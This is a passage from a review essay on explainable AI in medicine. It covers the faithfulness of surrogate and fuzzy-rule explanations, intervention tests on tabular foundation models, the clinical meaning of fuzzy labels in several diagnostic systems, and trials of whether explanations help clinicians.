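Rudin thinks better checks cannot fix this kind of explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argued that an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and users who can't tell which cases those are have no good reason to trust the explanation or the model.

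The 90% figure is less of a problem when the rules are used to explain individual diagnoses, because software can compare the rules' answer with the network's for each patient and withhold the explanation when they differ. Some patients then get no explanation, but nobody gets an explanation for an answer the network didn't give. Rudin's objection still applies when people use the rules to predict how the network will treat future patients, because this check doesn't help them.

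If a short set of rules matched the network on every input, a hospital could use the rules and discard the network, which is the outcome Rudin favours. This is rare because rules that match a network exactly, such as the exact translations into fuzzy rules, are usually as hard to read as its weights.

Rudin's other, more serious objection is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using completely different features. In Rudin's example, most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again after release from prison use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because these factors are correlated with race in the American data, a surrogate could imitate the predictions with a rule about race. According to Rudin, the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS, a commercial prediction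 tool, itself depended on race. Withholding explanations when the surrogate's answers disagree with the model's would not prevent this error, because here the answers agree. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

A summary can still be useful. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares simplified explanations to idealised models in science, which leave things out but still help people understand the world. This works only if users know where the simplification departs from the truth. The defence is reasonable, but a fidelity of 97% alone doesn't meet that condition, because it doesn't show whether the rules fail at random or always fail for children. A list of the patients on whom the rules and the network disagree would help much more.

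Some critics go further than Rudin. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports their view that these methods produce "mere rationalisations" of a black box's outputs. This description fits rules learned from recorded diagnoses better than rules learned from the network's own outputs.

Replacing the black box with a model designed to be readable doesn't guarantee faithful explanations. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) notes that researchers later found that many such designs, including ones based on attention, give unfaithful explanations. Concept bottlenecks that leak information have a similar fault.

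A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the disease. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that, in science generally, faithfulness shows what a model relies on but not whether the world works the same way. If the pneumonia network did treat asthma as a sign of low risk, a rule to that effect would accurately describe the network but be dangerous as medical advice.

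### Rules that name hidden units

Some extraction methods describe the steps inside a network as well as its answers. *xDNN(ASP)* introduces a method that turns a network into a logic program with a separate set of crisp rules for each layer. A typical rule assigns a class if the output of a certain hidden unit is at most −0.37, and rules for earlier layers specify when that condition holds, back to the inputs.

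On the XOR task, the networks were 95.1–96.3% accurate and the rules 92.6–94.0%. On a harder version, in which the answer depends on three of the ten inputs instead of two, the networks were 90.3–92.3% accurate and the rules only 80.7–83.4%, so describing each layer had not preserved the whole computation.

These figures don't show how often the rules matched the networks, because the paper measures fidelity by comparing the two accuracies instead of counting the cases where both gave the same answer. On the harder task, the network with 128 hidden units was 91.9% accurate and its rules were 83.4% accurate. The two could have agreed on anywhere from 75.3% of cases, if they never made the same mistake, to 91.5%, if the rules were wrong wherever the network was.

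The extracted rules suggested that only a few of the network's 128 hidden units mattered much, so the researchers trained a new network with ten hidden units. It was 92.1% accurate, about the same as the original. The rules were therefore a good guide to designing a smaller network, but this result doesn't prove that the original relied on only a few units, since the new network may work differently. A direct test would be to switch off the supposedly unimportant units in the original and see whether its outputs change.

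### Changing the network to test the explanation

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, included this kind of intervention in their definition of a faithful surrogate. Tabular foundation models receive a table of labelled cases, such as past patients with their diagnoses, and classify new cases without further training. The researchers proposed a simple rule for how each model reaches its answer and set four requirements for it:

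- The rule's predicted probabilities must have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
- Its accuracy must be within three percentage points of the model's.
- Kappa between the rule's answers and the model's must be at least 0.8.
- The rule must still match the model after an intervention that preserves only the components the rule names.

The rule proposed for a model called TabPFNv2 is a weighted vote, in which each labelled case counts towards its own class with a weight equal to the attention it receives in one late layer. The rule for TabICLv2 averages the model's internal representations of the cases in each class and assigns a new case to the class with the nearest average.

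The main text says that TabPFNv2's rule met the joint standard on 40 of 49 datasets and TabICLv2's on 43, but according to the appendix, these counts cover only correlation and accuracy. TabPFNv2's rule was also 5.0 points less accurate than the model on average, above the three-point limit.

The interventions are more convincing. When the researchers made TabPFNv2's late layer give equal attention to every labelled case, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about the same as always choosing the most common class. The model therefore depends on the attention pattern that the rule describes. But this test removed the component named in the rule, while the fourth requirement is to keep that component and neutralise the others. The test shows that the vote is necessary but leaves open whether it is the whole computation. Biloš and colleagues accept that later parts of the model may contribute when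 there are many classes.

Comparing the models' answers shows the limits of fidelity. TabPFNv2 gave the same label as TabICLv2 in 93.4% of cases, but agreed with its own rule in only 87.4%. Judged by fidelity alone, TabICLv2 would therefore explain TabPFNv2 better than a rule based on a layer that TabPFNv2 demonstrably needs. Yet the two models appear to work differently, and applying TabICLv2's rule to TabPFNv2's internal representations lowered accuracy by 33 points.

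A good explanation should also predict new mistakes. If TabPFNv2 relies on a vote, giving wrong labels to the cases nearest to all the others should lower its score, and the score fell by 3.7 points. If TabICLv2 relies on distances to an average, replacing every measurement with its rank should lower its score, and the score fell by 10.1 points. Both predictions held, but they did not separate the two explanations very well, because TabICLv2 also lost 3.3 points with the wrong labels and TabPFNv2 lost 8.0 points with the ranks.

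These rules are not fuzzy, and they describe comparisons between cases instead of conditions on findings. A basic intervention test for a fuzzy rule would be simpler. For example, the rule about temperature and saturation can be tested against the network that uses heart rate and saturation, on a patient with a saturation of 90%. Raising only the temperature, from 37 °C to 39.5 °C, increases the rule's firing strength from 0 to 0.75 but does not change the network's output. Raising only the heart rate changes the network's output but not the rule's firing strength. These two changes reveal an error that could go unnoticed if the rule and the network agreed on 950 of 1,000 patients.

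Changing the inputs in this way shows which findings the network uses, but not the steps it takes to combine them. To test those steps, researchers have to change hidden units, which can only test rules that describe what those units do. The attribution-based fuzzy rules don't describe hidden units, so they can't be tested this way. As with SHAP, the altered patient records should also be realistic.

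## Do fuzzy labels mean anything to clinicians, and do explanations help them?

A fuzzy rule can match a network exactly and still be useless to a doctor who doesn't know what the rule's words refer to. CiTIUS's talk announcement, *Paving the way from Fuzzy Logic towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes interpretable fuzzy models as easy to understand for users "no matter their background". That would make them linguistically transparent, meaning that people can state how they work in words that users understand as intended.

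This requires three things. The feature in each rule must mean something to the reader, as temperature does. The label must cover roughly the values for which clinicians would use the word. And the rule set must be small enough for someone to follow from the findings to the answer. The pneumonia rule about high temperature and low saturation is short and uses familiar features, but doctors could still dispute its labels. Many would call a saturation of 90% low in a healthy adult but acceptable in someone with severe chronic lung disease, so one membership function can't suit both patients.

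### Features without a clinical meaning

In *Transfer learning with fuzzy decision support for multi-class lung disease classification*, Yadav, Singh and colleagues (2025) combined an image network with 24 handwritten fuzzy rules to sort chest X-rays into six classes, such as COVID-19, tuberculosis and normal. One rule for COVID-19 applies if F1 is high and F2 is medium. They translate this as a "ground glass opacity pattern", a hazy area common in COVID-19.

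F1 to F6 are activations from the network's second-to-last layer. That layer has 256 units, and Yadav and colleagues don't explain how they got six features from it. They also give no method for matching combinations of activations to clinical findings. In one figure they name F1 "opacity level" and F6 "spatial patterns", without evidence for either name. They could have tested the first name by asking radiologists to grade the opacity of several hundred X-rays and checking whether F1 rose with the grades.

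The published rules also contradict each other. In the main list, rule 24 requires a high F6 and concludes tuberculosis. In a table of sample cases, the same rule requires a low F6, appears under a normal X-ray and stands for "absence of pathology". For the sample COVID-19 patient, rule 1 fires at 0.87 and rule 7 at 0.72, but the full rule 1 requires a low F3 and the full rule 7 requires a high one. Under the paper's membership functions, no value can be both low and high to any degree, so these firing strengths can't come from the full rules.

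Even correct rules would explain only part of the diagnosis, because the final score gives the network's output a weight of 70% and the rules a weight of 30%. Suppose the network gives COVID-19 a probability of 80% and normal 20%, while the rules fully support normal. COVID-19 would still score higher, at 0.56 to 0.44, and the doctor would see a diagnosis of COVID-19 alongside rules that indicate a healthy lung.

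Adding the rules raised the best network's accuracy from 97.8% to 98.7%, so they may be useful as a correction, but better accuracy doesn't show that F1 measures opacity. The paper also describes its data inconsistently, as 8,409 images in six classes and as 5,000 images in four classes that include lung cancer. It reports that radiologists rated the explanations highly, but one account describes five radiologists using a five-point scale and another describes twelve using a ten-point scale. Both accounts give the same acceptance rate for clarity, 93.2%, and the same level of agreement between raters, so it is unclear which evaluation took place.

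A feature can have an exact definition and still mean little to a doctor. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Radiomics-Based Detection of COVID-19 from Chest X-ray*, used texture measurements that software computes from the pixels by fixed formulas. The first on their list is "wavelet-HH_glrlm_GrayLevelVariance". The software keeps only the finest detail in the image, finds runs of neighbouring pixels with the same shade, and measures how much the shade varies between runs. A radiologist who reads that this value is "low" can't confirm it by looking at the X-ray.

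*A dominant set-informed interpretable fuzzy system for automated diagnosis of dementia* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2022) uses inputs that are much easier for doctors to understand. They include age, years of education, brain volume and the score on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point questionnaire that doctors already use to test for cognitive impairment. Of the seven inputs, only a scaling factor that fits the head to a standard template needs explaining. A doctor who doubts the MMSE score can repeat the test. But other software must measure the brain volume first, much as a network must recognise named concepts before rules can use them.

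### What "low" and "around" stand for

Zhang and colleagues trained five fuzzy rules, each with its own bell-shaped set for the wavelet texture. The sets peak at 0.27, 0.34, 0.39, 0.48 and 0.62, but the published rules label all five "low". Each of the next four features also has the same label in every rule. Yet the first rule scores COVID-19 highest, while the fourth and fifth score a different class highest. The published rules omit the remaining conditions, which may differ, so a doctor reading them would see the same words leading to different diagnoses.

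This may be a copying error, since the paper describes a five-step scale from "low" to "high". But the first rule's set has the middle of the five peaks, so it should be "medium" on that scale, yet the text calls it "low". Zhang and colleagues say they chose the words based on the peaks and domain knowledge. Doctors don't use this texture, though, so it is hard to see how medical knowledge could determine when it is low.

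Familiar words can also mislead. In *An intelligent Bayesian hybrid approach to help autism diagnosis*, de Campos Souza, Guimaraes and colleagues (2021) trained a fuzzy network on data from a mobile app that screens people for autism. They converted text entries to consecutive numbers, apparently ranking countries by economic importance. One resulting rule contains the condition "country is Spain". Because the fuzzy set is a bell curve on this scale, the condition also partly includes the countries ranked next to Spain, which a reader wouldn't guess from the label.

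Chen and colleagues avoid vague adjectives by naming each set by its peak, as in "MMSE is around 26". In a simplified version with two inputs, their first rule, converted back from a scale of 0 to 1, is "If MMSE is around 29 and brain volume is around 74%, then no dementia". "Around 29" is clearer than "high", but it doesn't show how wide the set is. By the paper's formula, an MMSE score of 28 is "around 29" to degree 0.65 and a score of 27 only to degree 0.17, though a doctor might well consider 27 close enough.

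Those numbers apply before the final training step, which uses ANFIS to adjust the fuzzy sets and the rules' conclusions. In the full system, this step raised average accuracy from 67.3% to 81.7%. In the simplified version, it also clearly narrowed and shifted the MMSE sets in two rules, so the rules' wording has to be updated after training. Chen and colleagues fitted bell curves to the data, but they acknowledge that choosing the membership functions with clinicians might be better.

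Testing whether a label matches clinical usage would be fairly easy. Researchers could show 100 doctors some oxygen readings and ask which ones they would call low. If 75 called a reading of 90% low, a membership of 0.75 would describe their usage well. The researchers could repeat this for patients with chronic lung disease to see whether the system needs a separate fuzzy set for them. The papers on lung disease, COVID-19 and autism report no such test. The test would be pointless for the wavelet texture, because doctors have no usage to compare with the label.

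### Rules that are too long

De Campos Souza and colleagues print two autism rules, each with 19 conditions. Ten are answers to the app's questions. The others are age, gender, ethnicity, jaundice, autism in the family, country, the app's own result, whether the person had used the app before, and who filled it in. The app's result already combines the ten answers, so each rule counts some information twice. The network started with 200 rules and kept 17. If all 17 are this long, a reader has to go through 323 conditions.

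The first rule classifies a very young girl as having autism, with "yes" for three of the ten answers. The second classifies a very young girl as not having autism, with "yes" for seven. If "yes" marks a sign of autism, as expected in a screening score, the two classifications appear to be reversed. Both rules also include the condition that the child filled in the app herself. These oddities are useful to anyone checking the system or its data, but they are easy to miss in a list of 19 conditions.

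Researchers often judge how interpretable a fuzzy system is by counting its rules and conditions. They may also count the labels per feature or check how much neighbouring sets overlap. The table gives the simplest of these counts for the four medical systems.

| System | Rules | Conditions per rule | Total conditions | Example of a condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung diseases | 24 | 6 | 144 | F1 is high |
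| COVID-19 | 5 | 30 | 150 | a wavelet texture is low |
| Autism | 17 | 19 | 323 | country is Spain |
| Dementia | about 14 | 7 | about 98 | MMSE is around 26 |

The COVID-19 system has the fewest rules, but each rule has 30 conditions. The dementia system has the fewest conditions in total, but 98 are still too many to keep in mind. It was 81.7% accurate, compared with 55.2% for calling everyone healthy, and it missed about a quarter of the dementia cases. Even these results may be optimistic, because the data came from 373 scanning sessions with only 150 people, and the paper doesn't mention keeping each person's sessions together when dividing them into training and test sets.

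*A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025) notes that a system with hundreds of rules is much harder to understand than one with a handful, and suggests that fuzzy systems could help because they can potentially describe complex boundaries with fewer rules. In a supporting example from *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (2025), it took six crisp rules to reproduce the class boundaries produced by three fuzzy rules, each with a single condition. A crisp rule covers a rectangular block of values, while fuzzy rules can divide up the space in more complicated shapes. The shorter list is easier to read, but someone who wants to know exactly where the diagnosis changes may still have to work out all six regions.

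None of these counts shows whether a feature is meaningful. The lung system's figures would be the same if F1 were body temperature. Yadav and colleagues also calculated a "comprehensibility index", which is a weighted sum of the numbers of simple rules and readable terms, divided by the total number of rules. Their best model scored 0.823. They don't say what makes a term readable, and if "high" counts, "F1 is high" raises the index as much as "temperature is high".

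### When several rules fire at once

In a simple list of crisp rules, one rule can determine the whole answer, but a fuzzy system usually blends the outputs of several. This bears on the criticism in Mendel and Bonissone (2021), *Critical Thinking About Explainable AI (XAI) for Rule-Based Fuzzy Systems*. The earlier patient with a temperature of 38.5 °C and a saturation of 90% had a risk of 70 because one rule gave 90, another gave 10, and the first fired three times as strongly. An explanation that quoted only the stronger rule would account for a risk of 90 rather than 70.

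A doctor can follow the calculation when only two rules fire. In Chen and colleagues' worked example, a patient has an MMSE score of 24 and a brain volume of 77%. Two of the nine rules fire, and their combined output is 0.776, which the system rounds up to a positive diagnosis. A chart shows how strongly each rule fires and its conclusion. The paper describes the output as 77.6% confidence, which is not the same as a 77.6% chance of dementia.

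The lung system is much harder to follow because an average of 8.4 rules fire for each X-ray, and 11.2 for each COVID-19 X-ray. Yadav and colleagues show only the top three for each sample case. For the COVID-19 patient, these fire at 0.87, 0.72 and 0.65. If 11 rules fired, the other eight could each reach 0.65, and the three shown would then make up only 30% of the total firing strength. The system has 24 rules for six classes, so the 11 are unlikely to all support COVID-19, and some of the eight not shown may well support another disease.

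A designer can avoid blending by letting the highest-scoring rule decide alone, as in the one-rule version of the Fuzzy Rule-based Reasoner. The explanation should then mention any rule that scored almost as high, because a slightly different reading might have changed the diagnosis.

### Do people understand fuzzy rules better than crisp ones?

In Khalyasmaa and colleagues' survey, specialists rated fuzzy sentences and crisp rules about the same, but their ratings don't show whether they understood the rules correctly. People can prefer an explanation that helps them less. In the 2021 study *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees*, 231 people recruited online predicted a computer agent's decisions better with a decision tree than with a text description, yet they preferred to use the text. Participants with more computer science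 experience leaned more towards trees and programs, so a format that suits its designers may not suit doctors.

Even crisp rules take effort to understand. In *RuleMatrix* (2018), nine people aged 22 to 30 used an interactive display of 20 rules, each with at most three conditions, extracted from a network that predicted diabetes. The participants took an average of 14 minutes and 43 seconds to complete 12 tasks and needed extra time for one that required comparing several rules. One participant had trouble understanding that the conditions in a rule could be combined only with "and". This misunderstanding would matter even more with the "interactive or" of the exact translations.

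Explanations may be harder to understand in a medical setting. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports six experiments with 100 people each, using explanations about recipes and about medicine. The analysis excluded people who got too many practice questions wrong. In the experiment on the size of explanations, this left 88 people for the recipe version and 73 for the medical version. The participants were members of the public, and clinicians would presumably find the medical version easier.

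None of these experiments included fuzzy rules, so they don't settle whether fuzzy rules are easier to understand than crisp ones. Fuzzy rules might be easier because there can be fewer of them and they can use ordinary words. They might be harder because, to predict the answer for a patient, the reader has to estimate several degrees of membership, combine them and weigh the rules against each other. With a crisp rule, the reader only has to compare each finding with a threshold. In a fair test, doctors would get a fuzzy and a crisp rule set of equal accuracy, predict the output for new patients, and then say which change in a patient's findings would alter it.

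### Can an explanation protect doctors from a biased model?

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is wrong. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to HealthDay News (2023), they read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. They diagnosed two of the patients without AI as a baseline. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see only the predictions.

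Predictions and explanations from a standard model together raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over baseline, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study (2023). When the model was systematically biased, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the harm.

The explanations revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This suggests that an explanation can correctly identify a model's fault and still not help the clinician who sees it.

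The asthma rule in the pneumonia project exposed a fault, but the researchers were checking the model before anyone used it. In the trial, clinicians had to notice the fault while also diagnosing the patient. A written rule such as "If the patient is old and bone density is low, then pneumonia is likely" might make the mistake more obvious than a highlighted area does. That is a good reason to test rules in such a trial, but the results for highlighted features are not evidence that rules would work. Clinicians might do better with real patients, whom they can examine again, or worse under the time pressure of a ward.

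### Accuracy, trust and over-reliance

Other studies have also found that explanations add little to accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans, first without AI, then with a prediction, and finally with a prediction and a saliency map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The map could still improve accuracy by a point or so, though practice could also account for some of the improvement because the conditions came in sequence.

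Clinicians may still like and trust explanations. The same review describes a survey in which 97 clinicians from several specialties rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for understandability and trust. Ratings alone can't show whether that trust would help, by leading clinicians to use a good model they had been ignoring, or do harm, by leading them to accept a bad one. The evidence is also poor, since the review rated only eight studies (15.7% of the total) as having a low risk of bias. One of these eight randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer, did better than LIME and another attribution method on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts.

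Correct advice from a model may matter more than an explanation of that advice. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, found that the correctness of the advice and clinicians' existing attitude to AI had more consistent effects than explainability. Wrong advice made clinicians perform worse. Only five studies measured all three of performance, attitudes and the decision to follow the advice, so it is often unclear why an explanation did or didn't help.

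More encouragingly, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one that deliberately gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones when they had explanations. In 11 of the 57, clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Good explanations, confidence signals and feedback on performance were among the factors that helped. But three of those 11 also found problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

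Many evaluations don't measure decisions. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten experienced clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, five in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine, answered questions about explanations for predictions of who needed to be hospitalised. Such a study can identify a format that doctors find understandable and practical, but the experiment with trees and text suggests that the preferred format may not work best. According to *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, tests in which experts perform real tasks are better suited to medicine but need considerable resources, so researchers often settle for lay participants or simplified tasks.

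None of the experiments described here measured how fuzzy rules affect clinicians' diagnoses. The radiologists in the lung study only rated the explanations, as did the specialists in Khalyasmaa and colleagues' survey. A useful trial would randomly assign clinicians to see a prediction alone, with crisp rules or with fuzzy rules, and would include cases the model gets wrong. It should report results separately for right and wrong predictions. If fuzzy rules made clinicians accept more predictions of both kinds, they could raise average accuracy in a trial with few wrong predictions but do harm in a hospital where the model makes more mistakes.
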